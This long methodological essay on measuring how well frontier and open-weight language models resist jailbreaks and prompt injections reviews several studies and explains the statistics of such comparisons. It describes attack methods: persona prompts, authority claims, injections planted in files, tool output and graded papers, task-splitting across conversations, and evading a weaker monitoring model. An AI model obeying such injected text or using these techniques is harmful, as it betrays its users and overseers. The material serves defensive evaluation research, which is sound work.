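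*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreaks and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fable 5 resisted better than Opus 4.8, as one would expect if a higher tier is harder to manipulate. But it also resisted better than its more capable successor, Fable 5.1.

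The scoring makes it less likely that the judges caused the difference. The same five language models checked every apparent success against each of the three targets, and a success counted only if at least four agreed. The panel could still make more mistakes on one target's style of answering than on another's. The targets may also not have faced the same amount of attack, because one iterative attack ran at only partial scale against Fable 5. A full run could have found more successes.

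Anthropic's own results suggest two reasons why Fable 5.1 might have done worse. The model itself may be less strict, since Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safeguards may also be less strict, since Anthropic changed them to block fewer harmless requests. Testers could rerun the attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 and separate the requests that Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped from the rest. This could show which change mattered more.

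The fallback also complicates this study's comparison of tiers. When Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8, the answer comes from the model it is being compared with. This tends to make the two models look more alike and could hide part of any real advantage Fable 5 has.

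## Relating resistance to capability across many models

Differences in release date, safeguards or extra training can explain almost any ranking of one company's three or four current models by resistance. Comparing a dozen or more models from many developers can show whether capability predicts resistance more generally.

### Choosing a capability measure

The capability score can come from one benchmark or from an index that combines several. Most of the studies below use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or MMLU-Pro. A score on a single benchmark is easy to interpret, but it can mislead when models have different strengths. Suppose model A scores 80% on science and 50% on coding, while model B scores 65% and 75%. A leads by 15 points on science alone, but B leads by 5 points when the two scores are averaged equally. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure when he presents the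 AISI results.

A benchmark also stops separating good models once they all do well on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that leading models already score above 90% on several older tests.

An index reduces both problems, but someone has to choose its benchmarks and weights, and scores from different versions of it may not be comparable. An index can also make the comparison circular. If one of its components tests whether models follow the right instructions when two sources conflict, the capability score already includes part of what the researcher wants to predict.

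*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced ordinary faults, such as missing information or an incorrect procedure, into the tasks of ten models. It then compared each model's loss of performance with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score. More capable models tended to lose less, though the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash are one index point apart, yet the faults lowered their scores on professional tasks by 4% and 47%, respectively. The faults were not attempts at manipulation, so these results are not evidence about it, but the same method could be used to study it.

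The study used two sets of tasks, and the models' rankings on the two were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.05 in the published results). The relationship between capability and resistance can therefore depend on the robustness test as well as on the capability measure.

The capability score should also come from the same configuration of the model that was attacked. The 2026 prompt injection contest ran most of its 13 models without reasoning but took nearly all their GPQA scores from a public database. If those scores were measured with reasoning on, they overstate the capability of the versions that contestants attacked.

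### Reading a correlation

The usual summary is Pearson's correlation, r. If model i has capability cᵢ and resistance yᵢ, and the averages are c̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(cᵢ − c̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient, r, is 1 when all the models lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Plotting attack success rates instead of resistance reverses the sign. In the comparisons below, a positive correlation means that more capable models resist better. R², the square of r, is the share of the variation between models that the straight line accounts for.

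More capable models can be usefully more resistant on average even when R² is small. The slope of the regression line is r times the standard deviation of resistance, divided by the standard deviation of capability. If r is 0.31 and the standard deviations are 12 points for attack success rates and 15 points for GPQA scores, each additional GPQA point corresponds to an expected attack success rate about 0.25 points lower. A model that scores 80% on GPQA would then have an attack success rate about 10 points lower, on average, than one that scores 40%, even though R² is only about 0.1.

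The same correlation is much less helpful to a shop owner choosing between two particular models. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models resists manipulation better only about 60% of the time.

With few models, the correlation itself is uncertain. To get an approximate 95% interval, the researcher converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of models n, and converts the results back:

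z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with the interval z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Small samples make even large correlations inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, but it was not statistically significant with only seven models.

### The 2025 agent competition

AISI's finding of almost no correlation comes from a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Prompt injections worked far more often than attacks sent as user messages (27.1% against 5.7%).

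AISI plotted the models' GPQA scores against their resistance to a selection of these attacks and found an R² of 0.097. The line slopes gently upwards, so r is about 0.31. AISI reads this as a minimal correlation and a sign that greater capability doesn't reliably strengthen a model's defences.

For 22 models, z is 0.322 and the margin is 1.96 / √19 = 0.450. Converting back to r gives an interval from about −0.13 to 0.65. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a fairly strong benefit from capability, including no effect. They support AISI's claim that capability does not *reliably* bring resistance, but they don't show that it has little effect.

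The plot probably contains fewer than 22 models. Gray Swan ran the selected attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. AISI does not state how many it plotted, but the plot's legend lists six developers, while the competition included models from eight. With 19 models, the interval widens to between −0.17 and 0.67. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, and models from the same developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

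Measurement error also tends to pull a correlation towards zero. If 80% of the variation in each score reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.39 would appear as 0.31. The choice of attacks could have the opposite effect, making capability look more protective than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were among the newer and more capable models at the time, could have had an advantage because they were not in the competition and nobody had developed any of the attacks against them.

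*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* supports its interpretation by comparing pairs of models. The o3-mini and o4-mini models had similar capability but very different resistance, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o without being correspondingly harder to attack. Such pairs rule out a strict relationship between capability and resistance, but we should expect them if capability has a moderate effect. With a correlation of 0.31, the more capable model would be the less resistant one in about four pairs out of ten.

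### The case for developers' effort

The correlation can't establish AISI's view that resistance depends mostly on developers' effort, because the plot doesn't measure effort. The 90% of the variation that GPQA scores don't explain could come from effort, the choice of attacks or chance.

AISI's better evidence comes from its own attempts to break commercial systems. Its testers recorded how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests. One system took 10 minutes, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. The newer system may also have been more capable, so this pair alone doesn't show whether capability explains the difference.

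A comparison within a single model avoids that problem. The testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, which companies defend especially heavily, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so the extra defences are the most likely reason for the difference. AISI adds that topics with few legitimate uses may also be easier to defend.

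These times show that effort can make a large difference, but they aren't evidence that capability makes little difference. They describe products with all their safeguards, and hours of expert work can't be compared directly with an attack success rate. AISI also suggests that capability could weaken a product, because an attacker could converse with the main model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read, and the monitor would miss the attack.

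### INFUSE and the problem of truncated runs

*INFUSE* compared 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software. The researchers planted 56 injections in files, settings and program output, and tested each one on the tasks it fitted. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the injections had an average success rate of 19.6%, as judged by a model from records of the runs.

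The researchers plotted attack success against an MMLU-Pro score, the average length of a model's runs when nobody attacked it, and the amount of text it produced while reasoning. The MMLU-Pro plot includes 16 of the 19 models and gives a correlation of 0.28 with resistance. That is close to the figures from the two Gray Swan contests:

| Study | Capability measure | Models | Correlation with resistance | Approximate 95% interval |
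|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 competition | GPQA | Probably 19 or fewer | 0.31 | −0.17 to 0.67 (for 19) |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | GPQA Diamond, a harder subset | 13 | 0.31 | −0.29 to 0.74 |
| *INFUSE* | MMLU-Pro | 16 | 0.28 | −0.25 to 0.68 |

The agreement among these results makes a weak positive relationship somewhat more believable than any one of them does alone. If the studies were independent, combining them would give a correlation of about 0.30, with an interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.55. But they test some of the same models and draw on many of the same developers, so the combined evidence is weaker than that.

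The *INFUSE* correlation also depends on a score that the researchers warn against taking at face value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may not reach the injected text or have time to act on it. Other results support the warning. Without attacks, Sonnet completed 62.5% of its tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75%. A separate check for traces of the attacker's goal, such as an altered file, found them in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs and 8.6% of Haiku's.

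Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most capable models in the plot, so its artificially low attack success rate makes capability look more protective. Leaving out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 probably has the same effect. Attacks succeeded against them 26.3% and 12.6% of the time, which averages out at almost exactly the overall mean, so adding these two highly capable models would flatten the line.

Run length had a stronger relationship with attack success. Models that took more steps to do the tasks without an attack were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50 between length and attack success, though this figure is uncertain because it rests on only 15 models. *INFUSE* also compared each model's longer runs with its shorter ones by subtracting the model's own average, and over 21,532 runs that correlation was about zero. *INFUSE* therefore gives no reason to think that making a model take fewer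 steps would protect it, for example by exposing it to less injected text.

The software around the model also matters. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple command-line program and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, because successful attacks often fail when repeated under the same conditions. Still, a capability trend found with one program may not hold in another.

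*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) covered more models, 34, and found that reasoning improved security but found no correlation between size and security. The 2025 competition gives only limited support for the finding about reasoning. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

### Hidden instructions in graded papers

When weak and strong models differ in several ways besides capability, a large gap in resistance between them can look like an effect of capability. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Wharton group behind the persuasion experiments, tested whether language models grading papers would follow hidden instructions to award full marks. The study used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Each model graded every paper ten times without an injection and ten times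 with each of six injections. The injections were either one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

The injections raised the scores of GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 percentage points, or about two marks out of ten. For Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the average increase was about 2.6 points. With more than a thousand gradings in each condition, chance can't explain the gap. But GPT-4o mini was both the only small model and the only old one:

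| | Older generation | Newer generation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | GPT-4o mini: nearly 20 points | Not tested |
| Large model | Not tested | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2: 2.6 points on average |

The difference could come from size, general capability, or more than a year of better training against this kind of trick. Testing a recent small model and an older large one, such as GPT-4o, would help separate the effect of size from that of age. In the study, GPT-5.2 resisted these injections well even with reasoning switched off, so reasoning before answering is a less likely explanation.

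The newer models also differed from one another. Injections barely changed Opus 4.5's scores, but long ones at the beginning or middle of the research papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 points. The same injections had no effect on Gemini at the end of the papers, where they worked best on GPT-4o mini. A test with injections only at the end would have made Gemini look as resistant as Opus.

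The control papers contained no added text, so some of the effect of a long injection could in principle come from the interruption itself. Adding a harmless paragraph to the control papers in the same place would have tested this. Wanjura and colleagues also used simple injections and did not adapt them to each model, so the small effects on newer models are weak evidence of how well those models would resist a determined attacker.

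### How training can reverse a trend

Differences in training between developers can do more than blur a capability trend. They can reverse it. Consider two invented families of three models each:

| Family | Capability scores | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 40%, 44%, 48% |
| B | 60, 70, 80 | 10%, 14%, 18% |

A straight line through all six models has a slope of −0.74, so ten more points of capability seem to lower the attack success rate by 7.4 points. Within each family, however, the slope is +0.4, so ten more points raise the rate by 4. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Family B's developer makes more capable models and also trains them harder against manipulation, so in the line through all six models, the effect of that training looks like an effect of capability.

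The overall slope is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between them. Family B's average capability is 20 points higher than A's and its average attack success rate is 30 points lower, so the slope between families is −1.5. Differences within families make up 40% of the squared variation in capability, and differences between families make up 60%:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.74

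A researcher can use the overall line to predict which of these six models resists better, but the line would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether a more capable model trained in the same way would resist better.

### Adding a term for each family

To separate the two, the researcher can give each family its own starting level:

yᵢ = α_f(i) + β × cᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the attack success rate of model i, cᵢ is its capability, f(i) is its family and εᵢ is the part of yᵢ that the line does not explain. The term α_f(i) is the same for every model in a family, and all families share the slope β. In the example, β is 0.4, and α is 24 for family A and −14 for family B. These α values can't be read as success rates, since no model has a capability of zero, but the 38-point difference between them is the gap in attack success rate between the two models with a capability of 60 (48% in family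 A and 10% in family B).

The regression gives the same slope as fitting a line after subtracting each family's averages from its models' scores, much as *INFUSE* did with each model's runs. This removes the effect of anything that influences all the models in a family equally, such as a shared refusal policy or training method. It also means a family with only one model in the study contributes nothing to the slope.

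The published results from *INFUSE* allow the same calculation for real models. *INFUSE* scores eighteen models on how many ordinary tasks they completed when not under attack, checked by running the finished work. Across all eighteen, attack success rises by 0.02 points for each point of that score, which is practically no trend. When each of the six model families has its own baseline (Google's Gemma and Gemini count as two), the rise is 0.23 points, so within a family, the models that did the tasks better tended to be easier to attack.

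That slope is weak evidence that capability lowers resistance. Its 95% interval is about −0.15 to 0.61, and more than three-quarters of the information comes from OpenAI's models, which range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and so differ in age as well as capability. A model that is better at computing tasks may also be better at carrying out the attacker's instructions once it accepts them. Still, the calculation shows how much the answer can change when models are compared only within families.

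### Differences that remain within a family

Models in the same family often differ in training, safeguards and release date, and family terms can't adjust for those differences. Suppose the developer of family B gives only its best model extra training, which lowers that model's attack success rate from 18% to 2%. The slope within family B is now −0.4, while family A's is still +0.4. The regression averages the two slopes to zero, although the effect of capability has not changed.

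Letting each family have its own slope would show that the families differ, but not why. A term for release date would help if newer models had better training, but in many families the newest models are also the most capable, so the effects of date and capability are hard to separate. A direct measure of safety training would be better, but developers rarely publish one. *INFUSE* suggests how much such a hidden difference could matter. In a matched set of attacks, 7.8% succeeded against Meta's SecAlign, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injections, compared with 29.6% against the ordinary model.

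## How many prompts, repeats and models are needed

The correlations between capability and resistance in the previous section have wide intervals because each rests on fewer than 20 models. Sending those models thousands more prompts would hardly narrow them. A comparison has three sample sizes, and each limits a different claim:

| Sample | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Prompts | How far the result applies to manipulative prompts that nobody tested |
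| Repeats of each prompt | How precisely the test measures a model's response to one prompt |
| Models | How far the result applies to models that nobody tested |

A thousand conversations with one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts, as the Wharton experiments illustrated. They are even weaker evidence about whether larger models generally do better.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) and its performance on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The calculations below treat the tested prompts as a sample from a larger population because future visitors to the shop will write their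 own messages.

### When every attack fails

*ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 5* (2026), a security vendor's report, describes testing Claude Opus 4.6 with 13 attack prompts at two levels of reasoning effort. The model passed all 26 runs, and three other Claude models had already passed the same 13 prompts.

If a model's true failure rate is θ, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

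θ_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 13 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 20.6%. The runs at higher effort reused the same prompts, so they don't double the sample. The suite can't rank the four models, because a model that fails one in ten prompts of this kind would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 59 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

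The textbook interval hides this uncertainty. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) from the observed rate p, so for zero failures it has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, where the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, did badly too. For a single success rate, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

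(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For no failures in 13, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 22.8%. Its upper end is above 20.6% mainly because it is two-sided.

Small samples can also make a harmless change look harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested a defence that paraphrases each request before the model reads it. Against Mistral-7B, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded with the defence and 10 of 20 without it. If the defence made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.75 (the p-value from Fisher's exact test). An interval for the difference in attack success rate, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 19 percentage points lower with the defence to 37 points higher.

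Both runs used the same 20 prompts, so a paired test suits the data better. McNemar's test is paired and uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. Even if the defence had changed just two outcomes, both for the worse, the mid-p version of the test, which is recommended for small samples, would give a p-value of 0.25. The difference is therefore not statistically significant even with a paired test, and the researchers say it is too small to support a strong claim.

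### Repeats are not new prompts

Replies to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. If a researcher sends n prompts m times each, the responses are worth this many independent observations:

effective sample = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Three base prompts run 20 times each produce 60 responses. If ρ is 0.5, these carry about as much information as 60 / 10.5 ≈ 5.7 independent observations. Further repeats would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which here is 3 / 0.5 = 6. Sixty different prompts run once each would provide 60 independent observations. A researcher who treats the repeated responses as independent will report a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) about a third of what it should be.

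The same problem arises when different prompts share material. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that standard errors that account for clusters of related questions were about three times as large as ordinary ones on a test with many questions about each reading passage, and almost twice as large on a test that translated each question into several languages. In a manipulation test, a cluster might be 50 requests that use the same persona prompt, or ten paraphrases of one false claim.

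The usual remedy is to treat the cluster as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, not individual paraphrases. This needs a fair number of clusters, because three base prompts give very little information about how much prompts vary, whatever the method. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered version of the textbook interval also failed on small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage throughout.

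Repeats are still useful, because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Researchers sometimes avoid them by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. At zero temperature, a model that would otherwise comply 60% of the time may always comply, and one that would comply 40% of the time may never do so. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that repeats cannot remove.

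### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of that size if it exists, and 80% is a common target. For two models that each receive their own set of prompts, once each, the number needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the attack success rates and δ is the gap between them. The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates near 30% and a gap of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.01, or about 330 independent prompts per model. Detecting a 5-point gap takes four times as many, about 1,320.

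Comparing manipulation effects between two models takes more data, because each effect is a difference between two rates. The calculation has four cells, since each model gets a manipulative and a control version. If all four rates are near 30%, the term in square brackets doubles to 0.84, and detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects takes about 660 prompts per cell, or 2,640 responses in total. If the control rates are 2% and the manipulative rates stay near 30%, about 360 prompts per cell are enough, because rates close to zero vary less.

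Researchers can also reduce it by pairing, which means sending the same prompts to every model. Some prompts are harder to resist than others whichever model receives them, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty. Miller gives a formula that covers both pairing and repeats:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' true success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's replies to a single prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats. Pairing reduces ω², while repeats reduce the contribution of the other two terms. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions with ω² = 1/9, but the example's stated assumptions give ω² = 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.

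The table below applies the formula to a 10-point difference. It assumes that all rates are near 30%, that half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between prompts, and that a prompt's true success rates have a correlation of 0.5 between any two cells:

| Repeats | Two success rates, separate prompts | Two success rates, same prompts | Two manipulation effects, separate prompts | Two manipulation effects, same prompts |
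|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 248 | 660 | 495 |
| 3 | 220 | 138 | 440 | 275 |
| 10 | 182 | 99 | 363 | 198 |

Pairing alone reduces the number of prompts needed per cell from 660 to 495, and also sending each prompt three times reduces it to 275. But the repeats increase the total number of responses across the four cells from 1,980 to 3,300. Repeats are therefore a good choice when well-matched prompts are harder to obtain than responses, as they usually are with hand-written controls.

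Other kinds of test suggest that the gains can be larger than in this table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with paired prompts, the randomness of replies usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 coding problems, pairing reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over repeats reduced it further, to 2–4 points. Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, so researchers studying manipulation should check the pattern in a small pilot.

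Adding more prompts won't remove an error that affects all of them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors which ignored the choice of judge and prompt wording were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large. In the safety test, differences between judges were the largest source of this uncertainty. Using three judges and three wordings roughly halved the standard error. Comparing two models under the same judges cancels only part of this error.

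### How many models

If capability is unrelated to resistance, three tiers will still fall in the predicted order of resistance one time in six, because three items have six possible orders. If the researcher would have accepted a trend in either direction, the chance is one in three. More prompts measure each tier more precisely but don't change these odds, because the order may still reflect training, safeguards or any other difference between the three products.

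Five models of different sizes would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 120. They would fall in that order, or in that order with one neighbouring pair swapped, 5 times in 120 (about 4%). Five is therefore about the smallest number of models whose order alone can support a trend.

A correlation across the market needs many more. To detect a true correlation r with 80% power, the approximate number of models is:

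n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

Here z is r converted in the same way as for the intervals in the previous section.

Researchers need about 30 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 between capability and resistance. To detect a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the estimates from existing studies, they need about 85, or more if many of the models share a developer. Comparing models across the market can therefore reveal a strong relationship fairly easily, but a weak one may stay uncertain no matter how carefully researchers measure each model.

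### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests. If the models are all equally resistant and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests aren't fully independent, since each model appears in four of them, but the risk is still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need a p-value below 0.005. Shaffer's procedure loses less power because it takes into account that some differences imply others. Suppose a researcher comparing models A, B and C establishes that A differs from B. Then C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining tests can produce a false positive. The first test needs a p-value below 0.05/3, but the other two can then use the full 0.05 threshold.

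Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find which methods work with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 items, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which also accounts for correlation between the tests. For pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test and the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the textbook interval for small samples. Arawjo found that this interval performed better in the worst cases than an earlier Bayesian method by Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. Nearly all the bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

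No correction can account for comparisons that a researcher made but did not report. A researcher who chooses a judge, moves the cutoff for partial compliance or drops an awkward model after seeing the results is more likely to report a difference that arose by chance. The best protection is to preregister the study by publishing the main comparison and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

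### A preregistered test of three Claude tiers

Mei ran two preregistered studies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 2026. In the earlier one, Mei made 720 calls, 240 to each model, using five published kinds of attack, including persona prompts, claims of authority and prompt injection. A Claude model rated each reply for harm without being told which model had written it. Mei decided in advance to count an average increase in harm below 0.3 on this scale as small.

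The increase was below 0.3 for four of the five attacks on every model. The exception was the persona prompt on Opus, with estimates from 0.29 to 0.38. Rescoring the Opus replies with Haiku moved the result across the 0.3 threshold. Mei's main conclusion was that more capable models were less resistant, with Haiku the most robust and Opus the easiest to manipulate.

The data can support the claim that most of these published attacks had little effect on these three models. It is still unclear whether the persona prompt had more than a small effect on Opus, because the estimate is so close to the threshold that a larger sample and a validated judge would be needed to tell. If the 240 calls were divided evenly among the five attacks, each attack had at most about 48 replies per model.

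The claim about capability is much weaker. Three model tiers would fall in a steady order, upwards or downwards, one time in three by chance. Mei found the same order in several measures, including refusal rates, but these all came from the same replies, so they aren't independent confirmations. The second judge rescored only Opus, so nobody knows whether it would have ranked the three models the same way. In some cases, Opus rejected the persona but answered the underlying request because it judged the request harmless. If it would have answered the control version too, the persona had not manipulated it.

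The follow-up study made 2,160 calls and included attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts across separate conversations. Mei predicted that Opus would be the most vulnerable to these attacks, but it had the lowest average harm score, 1.47 against 1.63 for Sonnet and 1.64 for Haiku. This was partly because Opus filled a template for a misleading opinion piece with harmless topics such as pineapple on pizza. Mei had preregistered the prediction and so could not later claim that the theory had predicted this result.

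The new result doesn't establish the opposite trend, though, because the differences between the averages are small and the study had only four tasks, each run 20 times per model and type of attack. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, those 80 runs are equivalent to fewer than eight independent observations. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that the ranking of these three models depends on the attack.

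### Fourteen models and seven base prompts

In a five-day sprint in 2026, a team on an AI safety training course tested whether more capable models are less affected by rewording. They chose 14 models with a wide range of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They measured honesty under pressure, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy. They used 26 variations of each base prompt, including typing errors, changes in tone and hypothetical framing.

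The team tested a respectable number of models but had only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, so a model's sycophancy score under one variation came from 12 replies, equivalent to about five independent observations if ρ is 0.5. The team found no clear relationship between capability and the effect of rewording. With so few base prompts, and many scores close to the floor or ceiling, this can't count as evidence that no relationship exists.

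Hypothetical framing stood out because it consistently made models more sycophantic, and the effect was significantly smaller in more capable models. But 26 variations and three tests make 78 combinations, and about four would be expected to reach significance at the 5% level even if none had a real relationship with capability. The trend also came largely from a few weak Llama models, so it may reflect how Meta trained them. The team acknowledged that they had selected this result from many and that the Llama models influenced it.

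The sprint's results support the claim that rewording a prompt can change a model's sycophancy score more than repeating the same prompt does, since this held for almost all the models. The result on hypothetical framing is a hypothesis to test in a new study. That study should use new base prompts, specify hypothetical framing as its main test in advance, and check whether the trend remains without the Llama models.

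### Seven models and one correlation

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, by contrast, sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and collected one response per prompt. That is enough to find large differences between individual models. Mistral-7B gave at least partly harmful answers to 62.0% of the prompts, compared with 30.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, a difference that would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

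The researchers compared all 21 pairs of models without such a correction, and 14 differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference on average, so most of the 14 are probably real, though the less clear-cut ones may not be. The researchers also didn't account for every model receiving the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt would probably have given narrower intervals.

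The 1,750 responses come from only seven models, so the sample size for estimating the effect of model size is seven. The rank correlation of −0.64 mentioned in the previous section has a p-value of 0.12. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22, which includes both a very strong advantage and a modest disadvantage for larger models. Seven models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that size is not a reliable predictor of resistance. A test this small would often miss even a strong relationship, so the paper can claim only that it did not detect one.

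The correlation also depends on what counts as a success. Most of the replies that the study counted as harmful were only partly harmful. If only fully harmful replies count, the paper's published rates give a rank correlation of about +0.32, so larger models appear slightly easier to manipulate. But those rates are based on only 1 to 22 replies per model, so this positive correlation is no more trustworthy than the earlier negative one. Phi-4, the largest model in the comparison, was also the judge, so it scored its own replies. The study gives useful estimates for particular models under a stated judge, but it doesn't establish whether larger models are easier or harder to manipulate.

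### A complete plan

The following plan tests whether the manipulation effect changes with model size in one open-weight family. It uses five model sizes, 300 base prompts in two versions each, and three repeats of each version, for a total of 5 × 300 × 2 × 3 = 9,000 responses.

1. **Choose the models.** Take five sizes from one generation, as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale as the family allows, with the same post-training as far as anyone can tell. Run them all with the same settings and numerical precision.
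2. **Write the prompts.** Prepare 75 base prompts each for persona prompts, framing, social pressure and prompt injection. Each needs its own request and wording, because 300 prompts built from 40 templates would be closer to a sample of 40. Write a matched control for each, and develop nothing on the five models under test.
3. **Run a pilot.** Send 30 further base prompts five times each to the smallest and largest models. Use the results to find floors and ceilings, check that the small model understands the prompts, and estimate the correlations in the power calculation. Also run one model twice under two different names, as a test in which the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Leave the pilot data out of the final analysis.
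4. **Publish the analysis plan.** Fix the scoring rule, the main comparison, the treatment of missing replies and the size of difference that would matter in practice.
5. **Collect and score the responses.** Send the prompts in random order and hide the model and version from the judges. Have people label 50 random replies from each of the ten combinations of size and version, and use these labels to correct the judge's errors.

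The main analysis turns each base prompt into a single number. For base prompt i and model size s, let Eᵢₛ be the share of the three manipulative replies that show the unwanted behaviour, minus the same share for the three control replies. The slope for that prompt is:

bᵢ = Σ wₛEᵢₛ, with wₛ = (xₛ − x̄) / Σ(xₛ − x̄)²

Here xₛ is the logarithm of the model's size and x̄ is the average of the five values. If these values are one unit apart, the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a prompt has effects of 67, 33, 33, 0 and 0 points from the smallest model to the largest. Its slope is −0.2 × 67 − 0.1 × 33, or about −17 points for each step up in size, so this manipulation works less well on larger models.

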